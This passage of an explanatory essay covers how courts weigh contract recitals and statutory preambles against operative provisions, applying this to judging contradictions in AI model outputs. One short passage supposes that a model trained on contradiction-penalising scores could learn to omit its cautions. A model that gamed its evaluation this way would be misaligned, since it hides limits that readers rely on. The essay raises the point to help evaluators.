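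In the earlier example, the labellers would receive 120 flagged outputs and 300 unflagged ones. Suppose they find contradictions in 77 of the flagged outputs and 21 of the unflagged ones. The 300 represent all 880 unflagged outputs, so the detector missed about 21 × 880 ÷ 300 = 62 contradictions. Its precision is 77 ÷ 120 = 0.64, and its recall is about 77 ÷ (77 + 62) = 0.55. Given sampling error alone, the recall could be anywhere between about 0.46 and 0.68.

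The labellers will also miss some contradictions. If the detector misses the same ones, its measured recall will be too high. Comparing the two labellers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many they both missed. Suppose one finds 30 contradictions, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second labeller found 60% of the first's contradictions, which suggests a total of about 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Together they found 36, so about four are missing. The real number is probably higher, because both labellers are more likely to notice the obvious cases.

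Disagreements between labellers also affect precision. Suppose both labellers find a contradiction in 68 of the 120 flagged outputs, neither does in 34, and they disagree about 18. Precision is 0.64 if the third person accepts 9 of those 18, 0.57 if they accept none, and 0.72 if they accept all. The evaluator should publish this range and quote some of the disputed pairs, so that readers can apply their own standard.

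## How courts resolve conflicts between recitals and operative provisions in contracts and deeds

A detector can show that the pilot report's caution and recommendation conflict, but the council still has to decide which one to follow. Courts face a similar choice when parts of a contract or deed conflict. A *deed* is a formal signed document that can bind the signer even if the signer gets nothing in return. If a clear recital conflicts with a clear operative provision, courts usually follow the operative provision. They disagree more about what makes an operative provision clear, especially about whether a judge should read the recitals before deciding that it is.

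### The three rules in *Ex parte Dawes*

The English Court of Appeal set out three rules in *Ex parte Dawes* in 1886, and courts in other countries have adopted them. Which rule applies depends on whether the recitals and the operative provisions are each clear or ambiguous (open to more than one reasonable reading). The examples in the table come from an invented contract between a mill and a baker with shops in Leeds and York.

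| Recitals | Operative part | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ambiguous | The recitals guide the reading of the operative part. | Recital: the baker wants flour for its Leeds shop. Clause: the mill will deliver "to the shop". The mill must deliver to Leeds. |
| Ambiguous | Clear | The operative part prevails. | Recital: the baker wants "a regular supply". Clause: the mill will deliver 50 sacks every Monday. The mill owes 50 sacks a week. |
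| Clear | Clear, but inconsistent with the recitals | The operative part prevails. | Recital: the parties have agreed on 60 sacks a week. Clause: the mill will deliver 50 sacks every Monday. The mill owes 50 sacks a week. |

The rules don't cover a document in which the recitals and the operative provisions are both ambiguous. A court then has to rely on the rest of the document and the circumstances in which the parties signed it.

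Courts prefer the operative part mainly because its clauses make promises or transfer property, while recitals explain why the parties are doing so. In *Feeney Brothers Excavation Trust v. Artera Services Holdco, LLC* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery noted that a contract doesn't need recitals. The court also reasoned that experienced business people know how to write a guarantee when they want one. If a guarantee is missing from the operative part, the likeliest explanation is that the other side never agreed to it. That reasoning is less convincing for people who write a contract without a lawyer, since they may not know that the position of a promise matters.

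According to a property law treatise excerpted in Alexi's *The use of recitals in deeds*, recitals can help a court find the parties' intention when the operative words are doubtful, but they can't control operative words that are clear. They can help because the parties wrote them to explain what they were trying to do.

### "All" and "desire" in *Wilson v. Towers*

The Fourth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, quoted the three rules in *Wilson v. Towers* (1932). In 1923, a Maryland power company had agreed to buy electricity from a railroad that owned all its shares. According to the recitals, the power company had no generators and had so far bought "all" its electricity from the railroad, and both companies wanted this to continue. In the operative clause, however, the power company agreed to take "such amount of electrical energy as the Power Company may desire". The price was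 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the railroad's stated cost of one cent.

In October 1928, the power company began buying some of its current from a much cheaper supplier, and the railroad did not protest. In July 1930, the power company went back to paying the railroad the contract price. Each company later came under a receiver, a person appointed by a court to manage its assets. The power company's receiver asked the court whether he had to keep paying the higher price. A committee representing holders of bonds that the railroad had guaranteed argued that he did. The committee read the recitals and the clause together as a promise to buy all the current the power company needed from the railroad.

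The Fourth Circuit ruled for the receiver. The judges found the word "desire" unambiguous in a commercial contract, and said it certainly didn't mean everything the company might "need or use". They accepted that recitals can help resolve an ambiguity, but only one that already exists in the operative part.

The recital and the clause may not have conflicted. The recital could have recorded the company's hope of buying all its electricity from one supplier, while the clause recorded its promise to buy only as much as it chose.

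The judges also thought that the receiver would have won if the clause had been ambiguous. When the parties signed the contract, the railroad was trying to sell the power company's bonds and wanted to assure investors that the company would have enough electricity. For that purpose, the railroad had to commit to supplying electricity, but the power company didn't have to commit to buying it. The railroad had let the power company buy elsewhere for almost two years, which suggested that the railroad regarded the contract as an option.

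### Narrow recitals and broad operative words

The recital in *Wilson* was broader than the operative clause. Conflicts are harder to resolve when the recital is narrower, because broad operative words usually include the narrow case the recital describes. The judge then has to decide whether the parties meant to cover anything else.

In *Chacmol Holdings Pty Limited v Handberg* (2005), a Federal Court of Australia case, a company had bought an insurance consultancy from Chacmol for $5 million, payable over five years. In a later deed, the buyer gave Chacmol a *charge* over its assets, which is a right to take payment from them ahead of unsecured creditors. According to a recital, the charge was meant to secure "the said debt", meaning the purchase price, but the operative clause secured "ALL MONEYS" that the buyer owed or might come to owe Chacmol. Chacmol had made further loans to the buyer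 after the sale and wanted the charge to cover them.

The trial judge limited the charge to the purchase price and an older debt of $378,000. He read the deed together with the sale contract and a written acknowledgement of the debt, and concluded that all three documents served one purpose. The appeal court reversed his decision, holding that the operative clause was unambiguous and prevailed over the recital.

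A law firm's note, MFMac (2020), describes a similar dispute over a €5 million cap on a guarantee. The recitals arguably applied the cap to the principal and other money owed, but the operative clauses capped only the principal, with interest and costs payable in addition. The court again followed the operative clauses.

Courts are more willing to let a recital narrow a *release*, an agreement to give up legal claims. In *Dunbar v. Dunbar* (1855), Chief Justice Shaw of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court described the usual pattern, in which the recital refers to a particular debt, the release itself uses general words, and the court limits the release to that debt. In 1954, the High Court of Australia similarly held that a party can't use a release's general words to escape obligations outside the transaction's true purpose. To find that purpose, a court may consider what each side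 knew about the claim at the time.

The trial judge in *Chacmol* relied on the 1954 ruling and saw no reason to confine its principle to releases. One possible reason to confine it is that people can release a claim without knowing it exists, so general words are poor evidence of what they meant to give up. A lender who takes security for "all moneys", by contrast, usually wants it to cover loans that neither side has yet planned.

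### Two opposite rulings on the Gainesville contract

A Florida appeal court read the same contract in opposite ways about six months apart. Parkwood, a developer, had built a wastewater pumping station at its Newberry Park development and transferred it to the City of Gainesville's utility. The station could serve the equivalent of 473 average homes, but Newberry Park needed only 170, which left spare capacity for 303.

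The station cost $207,531, or about $439 for each home it could serve. Under the contract, the utility would charge a "rebate fee" at that rate and pass the money on to Parkwood. The payments would stop after ten years or once they reached $132,901, roughly the cost of the spare capacity.

The parties disagreed about whose connections triggered the fee. The contract's unnumbered opening paragraphs described a policy of repaying developers when their facilities serve "properties outside of the original development". In the numbered clauses, the utility agreed to charge "any properties" that discharged wastewater to the station, based on the number "actually connecting". No outside property had connected, but the utility had collected about $379,000 in connection fees from the company that took over and finished Newberry Park. If "any properties" included Newberry Park itself, the city owed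 Parkwood the full $132,901. Otherwise, it owed nothing.

The trial judge ruled for Parkwood. She found the numbered clauses clear and refused to let the opening paragraphs make them ambiguous. She also reasoned that the parties knew how to distinguish between locations when they wanted to, because the contract set different charges for pipeline connections on and off the development site but made no such distinction for the pumping station. This argument has a weakness, since the pipeline charges depended on where a connection was made, and an outside property might connect at a point inside the development.

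In *City of Gainesville v. Parkwood Alachua Land Investments, Inc.* (2025), two of the three judges at Florida's First District Court of Appeal reversed her decision. Judge Tanenbaum wrote that a court can't decide whether a clause is clear by reading it in isolation. He agreed that opening paragraphs can't give operative words a meaning those words don't allow. But if the words allow two meanings, the opening paragraphs can show which is more reasonable. The phrase "any properties" presupposes some group of properties, and in his view the opening paragraphs identified that group as the properties outside Newberry Park.

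The contract's arithmetic supported him. The parties had based the maximum rebate on the 303 units of spare capacity, and Parkwood had to provide the other 170 to get permission for its own development. Parkwood's reading would let it recover costs it had agreed to bear, out of connection fees it would have paid itself if it hadn't sold the project. An earlier agreement was consistent with the city's reading. When the utility asked Parkwood to install larger pipes than the development needed, the utility reimbursed only the extra cost, $31,394.

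Judge Bilbrey dissented. He agreed that a court should consider the whole contract, but argued that opening paragraphs are not operative and can't make otherwise clear clauses ambiguous. He cited a 1942 Florida Supreme Court decision, under which a covenant prevails over a recital that differs from it.

The court granted a rehearing, and on 8 April 2026 it upheld the trial judge's decision in another split ruling (Minsky, *Fla. Panel Says Pump Station Contract Recitals Aren't Binding*, 2026). The new majority adopted Bilbrey's argument, in places word for word, as the extract in Florida Construction Legal Updates' *Prefatory Contract Language Cannot Be Used to Create an Ambiguity* shows.

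The new majority also relied on *Orlando Lake Forest Venture*, a 2013 decision of the Florida District Court of Appeal. There, a "whereas" clause mentioned a shopping center, and one side argued that the owner could therefore build nothing else. The court rejected the argument because the contract kept its recitals separate from detailed, numbered articles. Some of those articles dealt specifically with development and land use, but none limited the owner to a shopping center. The 2026 majority also drew support from how courts treat preambles to statutes.

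The two majorities disagreed about when to read the recitals, though neither claimed that a recital can override a clear operative clause. The 2025 majority read the recitals first and then asked whether "any properties" was clear. The 2026 majority asked this about the numbered clauses alone, and once it found them clear, the recitals could no longer affect the result. The *Dawes* rules can't settle this disagreement, because they cover what follows from a finding of ambiguity but not how to decide whether a clause is ambiguous.

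Both methods have drawbacks. Recitals often describe a narrower purpose than the clauses that follow, so a judge who starts with them may find ambiguity in almost any broad word. But if the judge ignores them at first, the court may enforce the literal meaning of "any" despite good evidence that the parties had a smaller group in mind. On these facts, the spare-capacity calculation makes the 2025 reading a more plausible account of what the parties intended, but the 2026 rule gives people who draft contracts a more predictable result.

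### A $30 million figure that guaranteed nothing

The *Feeney Brothers* case raised a different problem, because an operative clause used terms that the parties had defined in the recitals. In 2021, Brendan and Aidan Feeney sold their interest in a utility construction business to a company in the Artera group. They turned down a higher, all-cash offer from another bidder and chose a deal that paid them partly in cash and partly in equity.

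The recitals defined the equity as 187,500 "Exchange Units", "with each Feeder Common Unit having a value of $160.00". (Feeder was a company in the Artera group.) The total came to $30 million:

187,500 × $160 = $30,000,000

Feeder agreed in the operative part to issue "the Exchange Units" to the Feeneys' trust. According to the Feeneys, a partner at the private equity firm that had invested in Artera told them in May 2024 that a consultant now valued its stock at $0.08 a share. At that price, 187,500 units would be worth $15,000.

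The Feeneys argued that the units had never been worth $160 each and that, because the definition of "Exchange Units" included that value, Feeder had broken its promise by issuing them. The defendants asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to dismiss the case before trial, so the judge had to assume that the Feeneys' factual claims were true. Even on that assumption, she dismissed the case on 31 July 2026.

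Under the opinion, the recitals identify which units the trust was to receive and supply the amount of the contribution that the operative part credited to the trust, but they can't create an obligation of their own. The Feeneys had received the right number of the right kind of unit, and the judge refused to treat the definition as a guarantee of the units' value.

Other parts of the contract also counted against the Feeneys. In section 3.10, their trust confirmed that nobody had made any representation about the "value of an investment in Artera" except those in section 2, which covered matters such as Feeder's authority to issue the units but not their value. The operative part also provided that the trust "will be deemed to have made" a contribution of $30 million. "Deemed" suggests an agreed figure for the companies' accounts rather than a market price.

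The judge found that this reading made commercial sense. The Feeneys had turned down a higher cash offer in exchange for a share in Artera's future. Under their interpretation, they would have kept any gain if the units were worth more than $160, but the defendants would have had to make up the difference if they were worth less.

Section 3.10 is probably the strongest part of this reasoning. Without it, the Feeneys could have argued more convincingly that the stated value was part of Feeder's promise, because the operative clause depended on the definition. The decision is therefore weaker authority for a contract that defines goods by a quality in its recitals, promises to deliver those goods, and contains no disclaimer. For example, if a recital defined "the Grain" as "50 tonnes of wheat free of mould", a court could reasonably treat the absence of mould as part of the promise to deliver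 the Grain.

### When recitals bind the parties

Parties can make the recitals part of the contract by adding a clause such as "the recitals form part of this agreement". This prevents either side from arguing that the recitals lie outside the contract, but it doesn't turn every recital into a promise. For example, "The baker hopes to open a third shop" still only states a hope. The clause also doesn't settle which part prevails if a recital conflicts with an operative provision, so careful drafters add another clause that ranks the parts of the document.

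Standard linking phrases give recitals less weight than an incorporation clause does. In the Gainesville contract, the words "In consideration of the foregoing and the mutual promises set out below" linked the opening paragraphs to the numbered clauses, and the trial judge treated them as a sign that the opening paragraphs were only introductory. The operative clause in *Chacmol* began "in pursuance of the said agreement and in consideration of the premises", where "premises" is an old legal term for the matters already stated, but the broad operative words still prevailed over the recital.

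A recital of fact can bind the parties through *estoppel*, a rule that stops people from denying something they have formally accepted. For example, if two neighbours sign a deed about repairs to a wall, and the deed clearly recites that the wall belongs to the first neighbour, that neighbour may be unable to argue otherwise in a later dispute about the deed. The recital must be a precise statement of fact, and the person denying it must have agreed to it.

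Under a similar rule in section 622 of California's Evidence Code, courts conclusively presume that the facts recited in a written instrument are true as between the parties and their successors. The rule excludes recitals of *consideration*, which is what one side gives in return for the other's promise. A seller who signed a deed saying "the buyer has paid $10,000" can therefore still try to prove that the buyer never paid.

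Estoppel determines whether a party may dispute a fact, while the *Dawes* rules determine what the contract requires. The owner of the wall may be unable to dispute the recital of ownership and still have no duty to repair the wall, if the operative part gives that duty to the neighbour.

Courts have occasionally found an obligation in a recital, despite the general rule that the Delaware judge applied. English courts have done so where the wording showed that a party meant to be bound and the operative part didn't address the subject. For example, a contract to transport paintings might open with "Whereas the carrier has agreed to insure the paintings" and never mention insurance again. A court could treat those words as a promise, because they record an agreement and enforcing it wouldn't contradict any other clause. A recital that said "Whereas the owner is concerned about the risk of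 damage" would not be enough.

### Conflicts between two operative provisions

The *Dawes* rules don't apply when both conflicting statements are in the operative part. Courts first try to find a reading that gives effect to both. Lord Goff, a British judge, thought a document drafted as a coherent whole was extremely unlikely to contain a conflict that ordinary interpretation couldn't remove. *Internal Context* (McMeel, 2011), a chapter on how English courts interpret contracts, collects examples.

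In one lease from the 1920s, the tenant promised not to sublet without the landlord's consent, and the landlord promised not to withhold consent unreasonably. The court read the landlord's promise as a limit on the tenant's promise. A partnership agreement from the same decade used the phrase "nett profits" in two clauses. Because the clauses had different functions, the court held that the phrase meant profits after deducting the partners' salaries in one clause and profits before deducting the surviving partner's salary in the other.

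Judges can disagree about whether a conflict exists. In a 2005 case about a music contract, two judges on the English Court of Appeal reached opposite conclusions, and the third had to decide between them.

When no reading can reconcile the clauses, modern English courts reject the clause that conflicts with the contract's main purpose or with the intentions shown by the document as a whole. McMeel gives the example of an insurer that bought *reinsurance*, which is insurance against the claims it might have to pay. The parties had copied much of the contract from an ordinary fire policy, including a rule that any claim had to be made within a year of the fire. The insurer couldn't claim until it knew how much it owed its own customer, and it couldn't control how long that would take. In 1907 the Privy Council, an appeal court, refused to apply the time limit.

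Recitals can help identify a document's main purpose. In *Walker v Giles* (1848), parts of a deed were inconsistent, so the court worked out the deed's purpose from its recitals and kept the part that served that purpose. This fits the *Dawes* rule for ambiguous operative parts, because a document with two incompatible operative clauses doesn't clearly require either.

A specific term usually prevails over a general one. If one clause of a lease bans animals and another allows one guide dog, courts read the permission as an exception to the ban. Enforcing the ban in full would leave the permission with no effect, whereas the exception leaves most of the ban in place. The specific term is also more likely to show what the parties decided about the matter in dispute. For similar reasons, American courts give more weight to separately negotiated terms than to standard printed ones.

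The preference for specific words over general ones has limits. McMeel quotes a judge who complained about the "pernicious practice" of filling contracts with particular illustrations of a general rule. The illustrations are unnecessary, but they give the other side an excuse to argue that the rule covers nothing else. A list of examples narrows a general term only if the parties meant it to. In *Chacmol*, the specific words "the said debt" didn't prevail over the general words "ALL MONEYS" because they were in a recital.

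An older rule for deeds relies on the order of the clauses. In *Forbes v Git*, a case about a building contract that reached the Privy Council in 1922, Lord Wrenbury distinguished between a later clause that destroys an earlier obligation and one that only qualifies it. His example was a promise to pay £100:

- If a later clause provides that the person who made the promise is not liable under it, the court rejects the later clause, because nothing would remain of the promise.
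- If a later clause provides that the money is due only on a future date or after a particular event, the court reads the two together. The promise survives with a condition attached.

Lord Wrenbury's statement about rejecting the later clause was not necessary to the decision, because the Privy Council found that the clauses could be reconciled. Courts had long described the order rule as a rule of thumb to be used only as a last resort. McMeel argues that it is no longer good English law, and an earlier textbook called it "totally unscientific". A clause's position often reflects only the template the drafter used. The distinction between destroying and qualifying an obligation is more useful, because it separates clauses that a court can read together from those that force it to choose.

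For a will, the traditional order rule is reversed, and the later of two irreconcilable clauses prevails. If a will leaves a house to Anna in one clause and to Ben in a later one, and the gifts can't be read together, Ben gets the house. The rules differ because a deed binds its maker once it is complete, so a later clause can't easily take back what an earlier one has given. A will has no effect until death, and its author can change it until then, so courts treat the later clause as the author's final wish. But people generally sign all the clauses of a will at the same time, so the order of the clauses is weak evidence of a change of mind. Courts therefore use this rule, like the one for deeds, only when they can't resolve the conflict from the rest of the document.

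## How courts use preambles to statutes and treaties

Statutes, constitutions and treaties often open with a *preamble*, which states why lawmakers or governments adopted them. As with recitals in contracts, a preamble usually can't override clear operative words. But a public law can apply for centuries to people who had no part in writing it and to situations its authors didn't foresee, so judges often look to its stated purpose when they decide how far it reaches. They also have to decide whether to read the preamble before or after concluding that the operative words are clear, the same question that divided the Florida judges in the Gainesville case.

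### The majority's method in *Heller*

The US Supreme Court's *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) concerned a ban on handguns in Washington, D.C. Dick Heller, a special police officer, wanted to keep a handgun at home, and the city refused to register it. He argued that the ban violated the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which has two parts:

- Prefatory clause: "A well regulated Militia, being necessary to the security of a free State"
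- Operative clause: "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms, shall not be infringed"

A militia is a defence force of ordinary citizens. The judges had to decide whether the right covers only weapons connected with militia service or also weapons for self-defence at home. They chose the broader reading by five votes to four and struck down the ban.

Justice Scalia, who wrote for the majority, rephrased the Amendment as a sentence beginning with "because". On his reading, the prefatory clause gives a reason for the right but doesn't limit it grammatically, though the reason and the right must be logically connected. He wrote that the Amendment would be nonsense if the words about the militia introduced a right to petition the government.

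A preface can resolve an ambiguity in the law that follows it. Scalia gave the example of an imaginary law that first calls the separation of church and state an important objective, then provides that "the teachings of canons" have no place in the country's jurisprudence. "Canons" can mean principles for interpreting laws or members of the clergy, and the preface shows that here it means clergy.

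Apart from that, the majority held, a preface neither limits nor expands the operative clause. Scalia quoted an English court's 1802 observation that lawmakers often respond to one problem with a rule that goes beyond it. For example, a council concerned about dogs in a park might ban all animals from it.

The majority read the operative clause first because, in its view, a preface can only resolve an ambiguity, so a court must find one in that clause before turning to the preface. Scalia objected that consulting the preface any earlier would allow it "to produce ambiguity rather than just to resolve it".

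Scalia therefore began with the operative clause. The First and Fourth Amendments also use the phrase "right of the people", and there it refers to individual rights. "The people" means the whole political community, while the militia of the time included only able-bodied men within a certain age range. To "bear arms" normally meant to carry weapons in case of a confrontation. Scalia accepted that it could also mean "to serve as a soldier", but he thought it clearly did so only when followed by "against".

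Scalia then checked that his reading was consistent with the preface. Tyrants had eliminated citizens' militias by taking away the people's weapons, so an individual right to keep weapons would help preserve the militia. In his view, the threat to the militia explained why the founders wrote the right into the Constitution, but most Americans probably valued it more for self-defence and hunting. He added that the narrower reading would defeat the stated purpose, because Congress can decide who belongs to the organized militia and could take away people's right to weapons by excluding them.

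### The dissent's reply

Justice Stevens, who wrote one of the two dissents, argued that the Second Amendment's preamble sets out its object and "informs the meaning of the remainder of its text". The only object the preamble mentions is the militia. Stevens thought the omission of self-defence was significant because Pennsylvania and Vermont had already adopted declarations protecting the right to bear arms in defence of "themselves and the state".

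With that purpose in mind, Stevens thought that the operative words "bear arms", on their own, most naturally meant military service. Professors of linguistics and English had found 115 texts from the period that used the phrase, all but five of them in a clearly military context. Scalia replied that a phrase can be common in military writing without being limited to it.

Stevens also objected that the majority gave the preamble too little effect, contrary to an 1803 ruling that courts can't presume any clause of the Constitution to be without effect. Scalia answered that "operative provisions should be given effect as operative provisions, and prologues as prologues".

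The two judges agreed on more of the law than this exchange suggests. Both quoted the same sentence from a treatise on statutes for the rule that a preamble can't control enacting words that are clear and unambiguous. Scalia relied on it as a limit on preambles. Stevens stressed that the limit applies only if the enacting words are clear, and he doubted that they were, since the majority had needed most of 18 pages to interpret 14 words. A long argument can still lead to a clear answer, but his point has some force for "bear arms", because the majority accepted that the phrase had two meanings.

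If the text were ambiguous, Stevens would have required strong new arguments or evidence to depart from the preamble's purpose and from earlier court decisions. Scalia's method has no such presumption. But the order in which the clauses were read may not have decided the case. The majority said it would have reached the same result by considering both clauses together, because it thought an individual right served the militia better.

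### Recitals in European Union law

European Union laws also begin with recitals. The European Court of Justice set a strict rule about their effect in *Nilsson & Ors* (1998). Two Swedish men and a woman faced criminal charges over the breeding of Belgian Blue cattle. One of the men had bought semen from Belgian Blue bulls in Belgium, and the woman had used it to inseminate the other man's cows. Belgian Blues carry a gene that produces unusually large muscles, and their calves often need Caesarean delivery. Swedish rules prohibited breeding that was likely to make animals suffer.

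Under an EU directive, however, a member state could not "prohibit, restrict or impede" the use of semen from pure-bred bulls that another member state had approved after certain tests. Belgium had approved Belgian Blues, and the Swedish court asked whether the directive's fourth recital allowed an exception. According to that recital, breeders must avoid "any impairment of the pedigree", and bulls must come with guarantees that they are free from hereditary defects.

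The European Court of Justice ruled that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. In that case, Sweden could require a permit to ensure that people who inseminated cows were qualified, but it could not keep out a breed of cattle.

The judges also found no contradiction between the recital and the directive, because the tests were the directive's way of avoiding hereditary defects. Sweden wanted to judge for itself a matter that the directive left to the country approving the bulls. So the result would probably have been the same even if recitals had some binding force.

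Recitals can still strongly influence what a provision means, as the European Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk. She asked the company behind the assessment how it had reached that result.

Three passages of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, were relevant:

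- Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.
- Article 22(3) requires safeguards for people affected by some of these decisions, including "at least" the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision.
- Recital 71 lists similar safeguards and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision".

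The judges considered the wording of article 15, its context and the regulation's purposes. The wording varies between languages. Some versions emphasise that the information must be useful or relevant, and others that it must be important, but the judges treated these meanings as complementary. In considering the regulation's purposes, they relied partly on recital 71 and held that article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which handing over a complex formula would not satisfy.

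This is compatible with *Nilsson*, because "meaningful information about the logic involved" can naturally include an explanation, and the words "at least" leave the list in article 22 open. The judges also reasoned, independently of the recital, that people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. But of the three passages, only the recital mentions an explanation. A recital can therefore help define a right if the words of an article can bear that meaning. A recital couldn't support the Swedish ban in this way, because the article in question prohibited bans.

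### Treaties and Canadian statutes

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how countries make and interpret treaties, requires interpreters to consider a treaty's preamble. As Villiger (2009) explains in *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, article 31(1) requires an interpreter to give a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning "in their context and in the light of its object and purpose". Under article 31(2), the context includes the treaty's text, "including its preamble and annexes". A preamble can also help to show the treaty's object and purpose.

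An interpreter doesn't need to find an ambiguity before reading the preamble. A document published by the International Criminal Court quotes an account of article 31 in which the interpreter cycles repeatedly through three steps and gives none of them priority.

The Convention treats a treaty's drafting history differently. Under Article 32, *Supplementary means of interpretation*, an interpreter may use the drafting history to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31. The interpreter may use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Gardiner's *Treaty Interpretation* (2015) contrasts this optional step with the mandatory rule in Article 31.

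The majority in *Heller* treated the prefatory clause much as article 32 of the Vienna Convention treats drafting history. Scalia would have used the clause to resolve an ambiguity if he had found one, and otherwise used it only to check his reading. The Convention gives a preamble a more important role.

Under section 13 of Canada's *Interpretation Act* (1985), judges must read a preamble "as a part of the enactment", intended to help explain the enactment's "purport and object". The French version, quoted in committee testimony on openparliament.ca, is more direct in making the preamble part of the text ("fait partie du texte").

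Without section 13, someone could argue that a preamble lies outside the law because it comes before the words "enacts as follows". The Act does exclude some other material, such as the notes printed in the margins of a statute, which "form no part of the enactment". Section 12 makes a statement of purpose more useful, because it requires judges to interpret every law in the way that best achieves its objects.

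A preamble is part of the text, but that doesn't turn its statement of purpose into a rule. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Preamble* (2019), Canadian preambles generally aren't meant to have any real force of their own, though judges occasionally use them to interpret the provisions that follow.

The table compares these approaches.

| Approach | When a court may consult the preamble | What the preamble can do |
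|---|---|---|
| *Heller* majority | After it has interpreted the operative clause | Resolve an ambiguity or confirm a reading |
| *Heller* dissent | From the start | Show the purpose and inform the meaning of the rest |
| European Union | From the start | Support a reading, but not justify departing from a provision |
| Vienna Convention | From the start | Provide context and help show the purpose |
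| Canada | From the start | Help explain the law's meaning and object |

### Why the order of reading can decide a case

Suppose a council's by-law reads: "Whereas dogs have chased the deer in the park, no person may bring an animal into the park." A warden fines a woman for riding a horse there, and she appeals.

A judge who follows the *Heller* majority starts with the words "an animal". A horse is plainly an animal, so the judge finds no ambiguity and uses the preamble only to check that reading. Banning all animals protects the deer from dogs, so the reading fits the preamble and the judge upholds the fine.

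A judge who reads the preamble first might ask whether the council meant every animal or only animals likely to chase deer. If both readings seem reasonable, the judge uses the preamble to choose the narrower one and cancels the fine. As in the Gainesville case, the judges disagree because only one considered the preamble when deciding whether the operative words were clear.

The order of reading wouldn't matter if the woman had brought a dog, or if the by-law had banned "all animals, including horses". Reading the preamble first doesn't guarantee that she would win, either. The judge could conclude that the council chose a complete ban because it was easier to enforce.

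As with contracts, reading the operative words first makes the result more predictable, but it can lead a court to miss a real ambiguity. A lawyer who read only the second half of Scalia's invented law would probably take "canons" to mean principles of interpretation, without noticing the ambiguity. The final check against the preface might reveal the mistake, but then the preface would have exposed an ambiguity that the lawyer hadn't found in the operative words.

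The European approach avoids this problem by letting judges read the recitals from the start, while forbidding them to depart from the provisions. It is then difficult to tell an interpretation from a departure. The rider would say that she was interpreting "an animal" in light of the recital, and the council would say that she was asking for an exception that the by-law doesn't contain. The council could have prevented the dispute by putting its purpose in the operative part and banning "any animal likely to chase deer".

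## Deciding which statement governs in a model's output

Asking whether the pilot report's caution or its recommendation "governs" can mean three different things:

- Instruction: what does the report tell the council to do?
- Support: which statement does the evidence favour?
- Fault: which statement should an evaluator mark as the error?

In the pilot report, the instruction is to adopt the programme, but the evidence supports the caution, so the evaluator should mark the recommendation as the error. If the model had misread the size of the pilot, the instruction would be the same, but the evidence might support the recommendation, and the error would then be on page one.

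Reading the report is usually enough to find the instruction, but not to tell which statement is right. Wang and colleagues describe an answer in which a model counts six circles in an image, then lists three on the left and four on the right. The totals conflict, but a reader has to look at the image to learn which is wrong, or whether both are.

Blaming the wrong statement can do harm if a developer trains a model on the evaluator's scores. A model that loses points whenever it contradicts one of its stated premises could learn to leave out its cautions.

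### The *Dawes* rules applied to the pilot report

The table treats the opening page as the recital and the recommendation as the operative part.

| Opening page | Recommendation | Result under the rules | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: "A 40-person pilot cannot support any estimate of effect." | Ambiguous: "The city should take the programme further." | The opening guides the reading, so the city should run a larger trial. | Yes |
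| Ambiguous: "The pilot was small." | Clear: "Adopt the programme citywide, because the pilot cut costs by 18%." | The city should adopt the programme. | No |
| Clear: "A 40-person pilot cannot support any estimate of effect." | Clear: "Adopt the programme citywide, because the pilot cut costs by 18%." | The city should adopt the programme. | No |

The rules identify the instruction correctly in all three versions. An officer who asks what the report recommends should get the answer in the third column. But a clear recommendation isn't necessarily well supported, and the pilot has only 40 participants regardless of how the model words its advice.

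Clear wording matters more in a contract than in a model's output because a contract creates the duties it describes. If a clause promises 50 sacks, the mill owes 50 sacks, but a model's writing "the pilot cut costs by 18%" doesn't make it true.

### Why a report is not a contract

According to *McKinnon v. Baker*, a 1985 American decision published by Justia, recitals "do not ordinarily form any part of the real agreement". The pilot report contains no agreement, because the council only asked for advice and can reject it.

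The council's request is the closest thing to an agreed term. If the council had written "do not base any estimate on the pilot", a recommendation that based an estimate on the pilot would fail the task even if it turned out to be good advice.

Drafting customs also differ between legal documents and research reports. Lawyers put promises in the operative part, where experienced readers look for them. In research reports, a limit in the introduction normally applies to everything that follows. Models learn from both kinds of document and may put a limit in an introduction, a footnote or a caption, so a limit's position is weak evidence of its importance.

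Finally, a court has to decide who owes what, often after the parties have stopped cooperating. But an evaluator can ask the model for a corrected report within minutes, or leave the question open until there is better evidence.

An evaluator should therefore judge a sentence by its function in the argument rather than its position in the text. "The pilot began in March" is background, because the recommendation would be no weaker without it. The caution governs even though it appears in the introduction, because it restricts what can be inferred later.

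Legal rules sometimes depend on a statement's function too. Under the 2007 edition of the California Civil Code's *Interpretation Of Grants*, less clear words in a grant of property don't override a clear and distinct limitation. California also presumes that recited facts are true, and the Daily Journal's *Contract recitals* notes that this has led some courts to refuse contrary evidence. Neither rule would decide the pilot report's case, because its recommendation is as clear as its caution.

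### Judgments and verdicts that contradict their own reasons

A court judgment resembles a report more closely than a contract does, because its reasons have to justify its result. The Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest court for civil cases, considered a judgment that gave one formula in its reasons and another in its operative part.

A divorced man owned a house that he had improved partly with the couple's shared money and partly with his own labour. He owed compensation for the shared money. Both formulas started from the value that the building work had added to the house:

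- Operative part: added value × loan repayments from shared money ÷ total borrowed
- Reasons: added value × shared money spent ÷ full market cost of the work, including labour

Suppose the work added €200,000 to the house's value. The couple borrowed €40,000 and repaid €30,000 of it, and the work would have cost €150,000 if they had paid for all the labour. The man would owe €150,000 under the operative part but only €40,000 under the reasons, which exclude the value of his own work.

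The Cour de cassation held that a contradiction between a judgment's reasons and its operative part amounts to giving no reasons, and it annulled the conflicting part. It then went back to the Civil Code instead of automatically adopting the reasons. It found that a spouse owes nothing for value added by unpaid work, and arrived at the same formula as the reasons.

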